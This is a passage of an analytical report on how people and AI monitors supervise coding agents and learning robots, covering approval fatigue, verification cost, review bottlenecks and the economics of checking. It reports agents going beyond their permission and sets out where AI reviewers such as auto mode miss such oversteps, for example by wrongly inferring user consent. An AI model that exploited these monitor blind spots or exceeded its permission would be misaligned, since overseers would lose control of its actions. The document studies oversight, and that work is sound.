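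Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve actions in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but a higher interruption rate is weak evidence of close attention. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent mid-turn in only about 3% of turns.

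The comparison may also overstate the effect of experience. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent worked well from the start, and they may always have been more willing to trust it. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from these initial differences.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Few people will watch for 45 minutes, so approval settings and the final review matter most for these long turns.

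Users do most of their correcting between turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. An AI model classified the objections, and early adopters who publish their logs may be unusually demanding. Still, the developers objected about ten times as often as they interrupted, which suggests that people supervise mainly by reacting to what the agent has just done.

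An agent can also stop to ask a question, which resembles the robot-gated help described earlier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Both findings can hold if questions and interruptions are both rare, but neither shows whether agents ask at the right moments.

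### Trust or fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request for permission. Anthropic's engineers put the rate at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) later put it at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

One explanation is earned trust, meaning that users have learned which commands are safe and save their attention for the others. The other is fatigue, meaning that they have stopped reading. The two make different predictions:

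| Measurement | If users trust the agent for good reason | If users are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | Users still reject them | Users approve more of them as requests add up |
| Time spent on each request | Longer for risky commands | Short for all commands |
| Approvals after a break | About the same | Users reject more for a while |
| Use of automatic approval | Mostly for work that is easy to undo | For all kinds of work |

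*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar evidence when a company says that a person approves its agent's actions. This evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted mistakes. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would reject a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

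The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. But fatigue cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or cared little because the code wasn't theirs. Programmers working on their own projects would probably do better, but it is unclear how much. Anthropic published the result when it announced that another AI model would take over these approvals by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do them badly.

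If the figure is even roughly right, approving every action is a very slow way to catch errors. For example, if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to review, a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones spends about ten hours reviewing requests for each one caught.

The best evidence for trust is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Often the same people review both, so they have not stopped paying attention altogether. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Users therefore have the most to contribute when they review a plan. Plans are also easier to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe one in favor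 of a different design. The 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Both explanations could be true, since trust could grow over months while attention fades within each session. Many users no longer approve every action individually. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without the user's approval each time, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

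### Checking a finished answer

Reviewing only the result avoids these constant requests, but the user then has to tell a good result from a bad one. Verification cost is the effort a competent person needs to establish that an output or action is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of verification with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

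In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and read a log of every action. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the right answer.

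The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log was always available. Participants judged some correct answers and some wrong ones:

| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
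|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps explain why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but left out the details where the mistakes were. However, each summary came with its own three questions, which may account for some of the differences.

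For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the ordinary log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary log for four and the new display for the other four:

| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
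| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct verdicts came from people accepting correct answers they might otherwise have rejected. The new display made people faster and more confident but no better at catching errors, though a study with only 12 participants could have missed a modest benefit.

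The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Such a summary can save a reviewer time, but it is not an independent check.

With half of the answers wrong, people using the new display spent about 14 minutes for each error they caught. If only one answer in 20 were wrong and they kept the same speed and accuracy, they would spend about two and a quarter hours for each one. Their accuracy would probably fall, though, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

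Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added requests after seeing partial results, and one decided that five recipes out of six were probably good enough. This makes it hard to pool supervisors as Waymo does with its remote agents, because a stranger who can see that a car has stopped may not know whether five recipes are enough for someone else.

### Code review as a queue

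Software teams already have a formal process for checking finished work. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) assumes that large organisations were short of reviewers even before agents began to write code.

Suppose each engineer in a team submits two changes a day and each change takes a colleague half an hour to review. Everyone then spends an hour a day reviewing. If output triples, they spend three hours, and if it grows eightfold, they spend the whole working day. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in the year to March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level, but cautions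 that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

A shortage of reviewers can leave pull requests waiting in a long queue, or it can lead reviewers to read less carefully, which seems to be common. Anthropic calls review a bottleneck and says customers report that many changes get "skims rather than deep reads". At Anthropic, 16% of pull requests used to receive substantive comments. The share rose to 54% after AI reviewers began to read almost all of them, though a person still has to approve each change. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewers' findings as incorrect, so human reviewers had probably let many problems through without comment.

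Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's October filing for a stock market listing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In May the share was over 80%. These percentages do not show how closely people read the code. A rising share would mean more supervision if engineers read all of it carefully, but could mean less if they skim it.

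Anthropic checked past incidents on its claude.ai website and estimated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Its engineers had missed those bugs. But the estimate doesn't show whether such bugs have become more common as Claude writes more of the code, which would be a better test of whether review is keeping up.

Baumann and colleagues found that when an agent had written at least 99% of a change, an automated scanner detected about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in code that people and agents wrote together. Users also kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions (65%) than in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves (56%). This could mean that the agent's code was better or that users checked it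 less. The vulnerabilities make the second explanation more likely, although the two groups may have been working on different kinds of project.

The most detailed account of a review shortage is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a team that built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and produced around a million lines of code. As output grew, Lopopolo writes, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity", meaning the time people had to check quality.

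A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is roughly 670 lines each, so each engineer was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines a day. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take almost eight hours. The team instead made human review optional and had agents do nearly all of it. The engineers later lost some of the time this saved, because for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

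This worked for an internal test product with hundreds of users, where the team could fix most mistakes easily. Lopopolo cautions that the agent's ability to build features by itself depends on tools the team made for this one project, and that nobody knows how well such a codebase will hold up over the years.

Other kinds of work may be harder to review than software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that a computer can test code and that errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. If a law firm's agents tripled its output of contracts, the firm could not use automated tests to find out which were safe to sign.

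### A backlog of software flaws

Agents can find more security flaws than people can handle. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had already moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

Suppose an AI company has reported 5,100 flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who have fixed 200 of them. If each of the remaining 4,900 takes four hours to confirm, repair and test, the backlog is 19,600 hours, or about a year's work for ten people.

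A count of open reports can overstate such a backlog, because maintainers may have fixed flaws that nobody has marked as fixed. The count also includes recent reports, which would be open even if maintainers were keeping up. A list of how long each flaw waited for a fix would be more informative than the total.

Only part of this work is supervision. A maintainer who checks whether a reported flaw is real is checking the agent's output, but the flaw would need repair no matter who found it. Most of the work also falls on people outside Anthropic, much as the San Francisco outage took up emergency dispatchers' time. A company that doesn't employ the people who handle its agents' output has less reason to slow the agents down when those people fall behind. The shortage of people in this case limits how much good the agents do without limiting how many flaws they can report.

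### Whether corrections last

Corrections are worthwhile in a robot fleet because of their long-term benefit, but a user who corrects the same mistake every week gets little of that benefit. Whether a correction lasts depends on whether the system saves it or trains on it. Claude Code can keep a user's standing instructions for later sessions, and Cursor retrains its model on how users respond. Participants in the second and third Magentic-UI studies judged finished jobs, so nothing they noticed could change the agent.

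Engineers on the OpenAI team first turned review comments and bug reports into written guidance that Codex could consult. If that was not enough, they turned the guidance into an automatic check on the code. Background agents now look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This replaced the Friday clean-ups, so storing the corrections apparently saved repeated work.

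Stored corrections also need maintenance. The team first put all its guidance into one large file, which left the agent less room for the task and soon filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent now searches those documents for outdated guidance.

There is less evidence that memory reduces supervision more generally. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models and the users' skills may have improved in those months, so memory may have had little to do with the drop in interventions. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the same series of jobs with and without its stored corrections, and counting how often users had to repeat themselves.

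An agent could also learn when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that records which commands a user approves, rejects or edits, and turns this history into written policies about when to consult the user. Its developers have not yet run a controlled study of how well this works.

An agent that keeps learning could learn the wrong lesson from a tired user. If the user approves 97% of requests without reading them, the agent may conclude that it no longer needs to ask about those kinds of commands, and the user loses the chance to stop a dangerous one later. Rejections and edits are probably better evidence of what a user wants, because they take more effort than clicking "approve". The agent could also give less weight to approvals that arrive within a second or two, or late in a long session.

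## Using AI to supervise AI

An agent that requests permission 100 times an hour could send most of those requests to another AI system instead of its user. This would weaken the third premise of the bottleneck argument, that nothing cheaper can replace human attention. AI can take over three kinds of supervisory work:

- Sorting: software picks out the cases a person should look at, as Sirius-Fleet does when it predicts that a robot is about to fail.
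- Deciding: software approves or blocks actions, and people never see most of the cases.
- Correcting: software takes control of a struggling robot and gets it out of trouble.

### Sorting cases for people

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so people review about 209 cases instead of 10,000. Only about 4% of the flagged actions are harmful, and the monitor misses one harmful action.

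If each case takes a minute to review, the monitor cuts the work from 167 hours to three and a half. Supervision may get only slightly worse, because people also miss rare errors. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful actions they look at, they catch 7 of the 10 by reading every case and about 6 by reading only the flagged ones. They might even do better with the flagged cases, because harmful actions are much more common among them.

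These rates describe the monitor's performance on the agent as it was when someone measured them. If the agent keeps learning, they can go out of date:

| Change in the agent | Cases to review | Flags that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 4.3% | 1 |
| Only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | 201 | 0.4% | 0.1 on average |
| New, harmless habits look suspicious, so the monitor wrongly flags 6% | 608 | 1.5% | 1 |
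| A new kind of harm appears, so the monitor catches only 50% | 205 | 2.4% | 5 |

The last change is the most worrying because it is hard to notice. Reviewers get about as many cases as before but find 5 harmful actions instead of 9, so the agent appears to have become safer.

Someone checking a random sample of the unflagged actions would have to read about 45% of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five harmful actions that the monitor missed. Running 100 known harmful actions through the monitor after every update takes much less work, but like other regression tests, it can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

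### Deciding in a person's place

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI reviewers to decide on their coding agents' permission requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent Codex inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent needs no permission.
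- 720 needed permission, and the AI reviewer approved 713 of them.
- The reviewer refused the other 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of these cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. But the sandbox, which enforces fixed limits, had already made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions.

The breakdown doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

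Anthropic's reviewer, called auto mode, works in two steps. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower check examines only what the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, Anthropic found that the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, adding the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

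At these rates, the filter alone would stop about 860 of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example and miss fewer than one of the 10 harmful ones. Both steps together would stop about 48 actions and miss one or two harmful ones. The developer has to choose between more interruptions and more missed harm. The miss rate for both steps together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, because it was measured on only 52 cases.

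In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the shared history. A more capable reviewer might make this mistake less often, but sometimes only the user knows what they meant.

In the test described earlier, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic reports that the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. That is about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught, so the same commands tended to get past both. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Attentive reviewers would presumably have raised it more.

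Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

An independent test was much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave auto mode tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of their permission were deliberately left unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, 142 of which went beyond its permission, and auto mode let 115 of those through. Some got through because auto mode doesn't review every kind of action, but it still missed 70.3% of the oversteps among the actions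 it did review.

The published error rates differ widely:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, synthetic cases | 9.7% | At most 0.9%, on real requests |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 17% | 0.4%, on real actions |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The tests used different versions and different definitions of harm, so the table can't rank the two products. It does show that a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on the cases it is given. If an agent learns to take on vaguer jobs, the 11% could become a poor estimate even if the monitor stays the same.

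The monitor changes too, so someone has to check its updates as well as the agent's. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the safety research company Apollo Research tested it on new simulated attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so some of the time saved on approvals may go into reviewing finished work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

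### Correcting robots without a person

Robots that learn by trial and error on real equipment often get stuck. In an established method called HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it stops making progress. Three systems published in 2026 automate much of this work.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, describe software that steps in when a robot's progress stalls:

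1. A model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, from 0 to 1.
2. The software compares progress over the last eight steps with an expected rate.
3. If progress is too slow, it searches its memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that later improved.
4. It moves the robot towards the better position from that attempt.

The score for stalled progress is:

R = (1 − V) × Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

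V is the current estimate, ΔVᵢ is how much the estimate changed i steps ago, and the sum covers i = 0 to 7. A robot stuck at 0.3 for eight steps scores about 0.02, while one that reached 0.3 by gaining 0.01 per step scores about −0.02. Adding up several steps keeps the software from reacting to every brief setback, such as when the robot adjusts its grip.

Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene with one robot arm on five tabletop tasks: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. People controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, a reduction of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 100 test attempts per method, the increase in success could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues say people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

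AutoSERL, presented in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), needs only one human demonstration, which its software uses to correct the robot arm. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software moves it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the software returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

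The robots trained with AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks: inserting a plug, inserting a USB connector, hanging up each of three objects, and opening a drawer. On five of the six, training took no longer than with human corrections. But the objects started in the same positions each time, except in an extra test with the plug. People still had to record the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it, set thresholds, and label the attempts as successes or failures. The researchers expect AutoSERL to struggle when a task can fail in many ways.

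A later comparison supports that expectation. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tested the successor to UniIntervene against all three methods on five tasks, again with one arm:

| Method | Training steps under human control | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

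With AutoSERL, people controlled 0.1% of the steps for tube insertion but 33.55% for towel folding. In a ring-moving task, AutoSERL sometimes closed the gripper without catching the ring but still continued along the demonstrated path.

UniIntervene++ can reopen the gripper and try again. It chooses among the robot's own policy, a return to a demonstrated path, and a controller that combines ready-made movements according to where the objects are. When the researchers removed this controller, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks tested, so some of the operator's work has probably moved to the engineers who prepare the controller. Automated help controlled the robot for about 55% of the training steps, so the robot still needed a lot of correction, but little of it came from people.

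At 0.77%, a human would be in control for less than a minute of a two-hour training run. But the system keeps a human override for emergencies, so, as with Sirius, it saves little labour if someone still has to stay and watch.

These systems also show why automated help has to change as the robot learns. Lin and colleagues argue that fixed rules for when to step in suit a policy poorly as it improves, so UniIntervene++ regularly withdraws its help to test what the robot can do alone. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. In the AutoSERL study, when the help never stopped, the robot's success at opening the drawer peaked and then declined.

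### Whether AI checkers share blind spots

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Because machine checks are cheap, companies can count more work as verified. But if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system it checks, those errors remain, and the work can get worse while the share counted as verified looks stable. The argument is part of a wider economic model, which assumes that AI systems share many errors rather than measuring how many.

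How much a second checker helps depends on the correlation between the two checkers' errors. If each misses a share p of the errors and the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 6%, so the second checker helps much less than a company might expect.

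The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had models from three companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time on average, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The researchers estimated that the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers rather than in the models' choices.

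Other studies point the same way:

- *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of AI judge tended to err in the same places as language models.

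These results support Catalini and colleagues' assumption only indirectly. They show that AI judges share errors with one another, while the objection is about a checker that shares errors with the system whose work it checks.

An obvious response is to use a different model as the checker. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

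The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than simply a different model, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than a single review by Claude. Planted errors also may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself, which it seems most likely to overlook.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller, open models, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Weaker checkers may make different mistakes simply because they make more mistakes overall.

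### Tests and proofs

A checker can also test work instead of relying only on its own judgement. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run the code. Running a program can reveal a crash even when several models thought the code looked correct. Similar tests can check a robot's work. Two vision models might both overlook a phone charger missing from a box, but a scale under the box would show that it is too light.

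If an agent misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests may repeat the misunderstanding, and the program may pass them all and still do the wrong thing. A test can also measure too little. Weighing a box, for example, won't reveal that it contains the wrong charger if both chargers weigh the same. People therefore still have to decide which tests are worth running.

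Machine-checked proofs offer stronger assurance. An AI system can write a proof that a program always meets a precisely stated requirement, and a conventional program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows. The proof checker doesn't learn from the AI's training data, so there is no reason to expect it to share the AI's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues agree that mathematical proofs are among the results people can safely use without understanding how an AI system found them, because checking is much easier than understanding.

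However, the proof covers only what the statement includes. If a programmer requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The programmer also has to require that the result contain exactly the same items as the original list. A competent person can check this full requirement in a minute, and it remains valid however often the agent rewrites the program. Nobody can yet state as exactly what makes a shirt well folded or advice good, so proofs can't replace the people who judge such work.

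## How scarce supervision shapes deployment and autonomy

AI checkers and proofs can make supervision cheaper, but a company still has to decide whether a system is worth running at the price that remains. If the company counts every cost, including harm to other people, another hour of operation is worthwhile when:

value > machine cost + supervision cost + expected remaining harm

supervision cost = wage × intervention rate × handling time ÷ share of paid time in use

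Remaining harm is the harm that supervision fails to prevent. Dividing by the share of paid time in use accounts for the hours operators spend waiting for requests.

Suppose a packing robot does $20 worth of work an hour and costs $6 an hour to own and run. It needs two minutes of help six times an hour. Operators earn $30 an hour and spend 60% of their paid time helping robots, so supervision costs $30 × 6 × 1/30 ÷ 0.6 = $10 an hour. Adding $1 an hour for expected remaining harm brings the total cost to $17, so the robot makes a net $3 an hour.

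A shortage of supervisors could turn this profit into a loss if wages rose above $39 an hour, or if the company needed so many spare staff for busy periods that operators were occupied only 40% of the time. In the second case, supervision would cost $15 an hour and the robot would lose $2 an hour. The formula covers only interventions. A full-time monitor would add a whole wage, and resets, approvals and update checks would need separate terms.

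A supervised AI system can have value beyond the work it does. The Wire China describes an autonomous bus in the Chinese district of Luohu that seats eight, costs several times as much as a regular bus and has an operator who takes over in heavy traffic. The bus probably isn't worth the expense as transport. According to the operator, its purpose is to advertise the district as a technology hub, and it has attracted investors and foreign tourists.

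When a company cannot hire more supervisors at any wage, even if only for a few months, it should rank tasks by what they earn per hour of supervisors' attention. The packing robot earns $13 an hour before supervision costs and needs 12 minutes of help in that hour, so it earns $65 per hour of attention. A towel-folding robot that earns only $5 an hour but needs 3 minutes of help earns $100 per hour of attention. With 100 hours of attention, the company can earn $10,000 from towels or $6,500 from packing, so a shortage of supervisors can favour simple work over more valuable work.

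### Which tasks pass first

Tasks pass this test more easily if they are quick to check, easy to reverse and tolerant of delay. Quick checks reduce the time operators spend on each request. Mistakes do less lasting harm if people can undo them. If a machine can wait, its requests can queue, so the company needs fewer spare operators.

| Task | Cheap to check | Easy to reverse | Tolerant of delay |
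|---|---|---|---|
| Folding shirts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing code for an internal tool | Mostly, with tests | Usually | Yes |
| Packing orders | Yes | Until the box ships | For a while |
| Drafting contracts | No | Until someone signs | Usually |
| Driving passengers | Partly | No | No |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Reid and colleagues include long-term planning among the tasks that are difficult to supervise, because nobody can check whether a plan was the best one and early errors affect every later step.

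Driving rates poorly in the table, yet robotaxis carry paying passengers every day. A Waymo car needs so little remote help per hour that its operator can afford to keep spare staff and respond quickly. The three traits make deployment easier, but a low enough intervention rate can compensate for their absence.

### A model in which checking becomes the limit

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

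cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The outcome may be known within milliseconds for a programming error or only after years for an investment. An expert can often judge the outcome early, which lowers the cost of checking, but experts also earn more. If someone with four times the experience checks work four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

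A company automates a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two thresholds create four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

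More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top without making them easier to verify. Work that once only people could do, and that is hard to check, therefore ends up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

The bottleneck argument predicts that companies will leave such tasks alone. Catalini and colleagues predict that competition will push companies to deploy agents on them unchecked. They measure the result as:

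harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × agent work

Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agents' work matches what people intended. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, people verify 60% of it, and alignment is 0.9. Harmful output is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours. If agent work grows tenfold while verified work only doubles, the verified share falls to 12% and harmful output rises 22-fold to 880 hours, even though alignment stays at 0.9.

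### Whether checking stays expensive

The model's treatment of slow feedback is its least convincing part. Nobody pays a checker to wait three years to see whether an investment succeeds. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker remains responsible during those years. But responsibility for a loss is a financial risk, and a company with enough capital can carry thousands of such risks at once, many more than the number of screens a person can watch. Slow feedback can therefore make work expensive to insure without taking up many hours of human attention.

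The cost of checking can also fall. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured how AI reviewers affect agents' results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With one reviewer and one round of checking, agents got 62.7% of tasks right at a total cost of $0.47 per attempt. A second round raised the success rate to 65.6% and the cost to $0.61. When four reviewers worked in parallel, their checks cost about $0.14, the same as 17 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour.

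Even so, about a third of the attempts failed. A second round lowered one model's success rate from 60.7% to 58.3%, so more checking does not always help. Reviewers this cheap seem worth using on almost any task, but too many failures remain for them to replace people where a failure does serious harm.

The theoretical paper *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes between checking that is difficult because it requires professional judgement and checking that is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it. In the second case, better tools should make checking less of an obstacle to adopting agents.

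Even when human checks are still necessary, many people can sometimes rely on one person's check. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes AI-assisted translation of economics research into statements that a proof checker can verify. Someone still has to confirm that each translated statement means the same as the original. But once one person has confirmed the definition of a common concept such as convexity, others can ideally reuse it. The model's formula counts every check separately, so it would overstate how much human checking this kind of work needs.

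Companies may also stop checking because AI has improved. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how carefully to check it. Small changes in ability can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $25. If the AI gets 10% of tasks wrong, a check prevents an average loss of $2.50, so it is worth doing. If the error rate falls to 6%, a check prevents an average loss of only $1.50, so the worker stops checking. Uncaught errors then rise from zero to 6% of tasks.

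The worker's choice is reasonable if the $25 covers all the harm. Catalini and colleagues' model largely excludes such cases because it counts only verified work as useful output. An unchecked coding agent that is right 95% of the time is often worth using if its mistakes are easy to fix.

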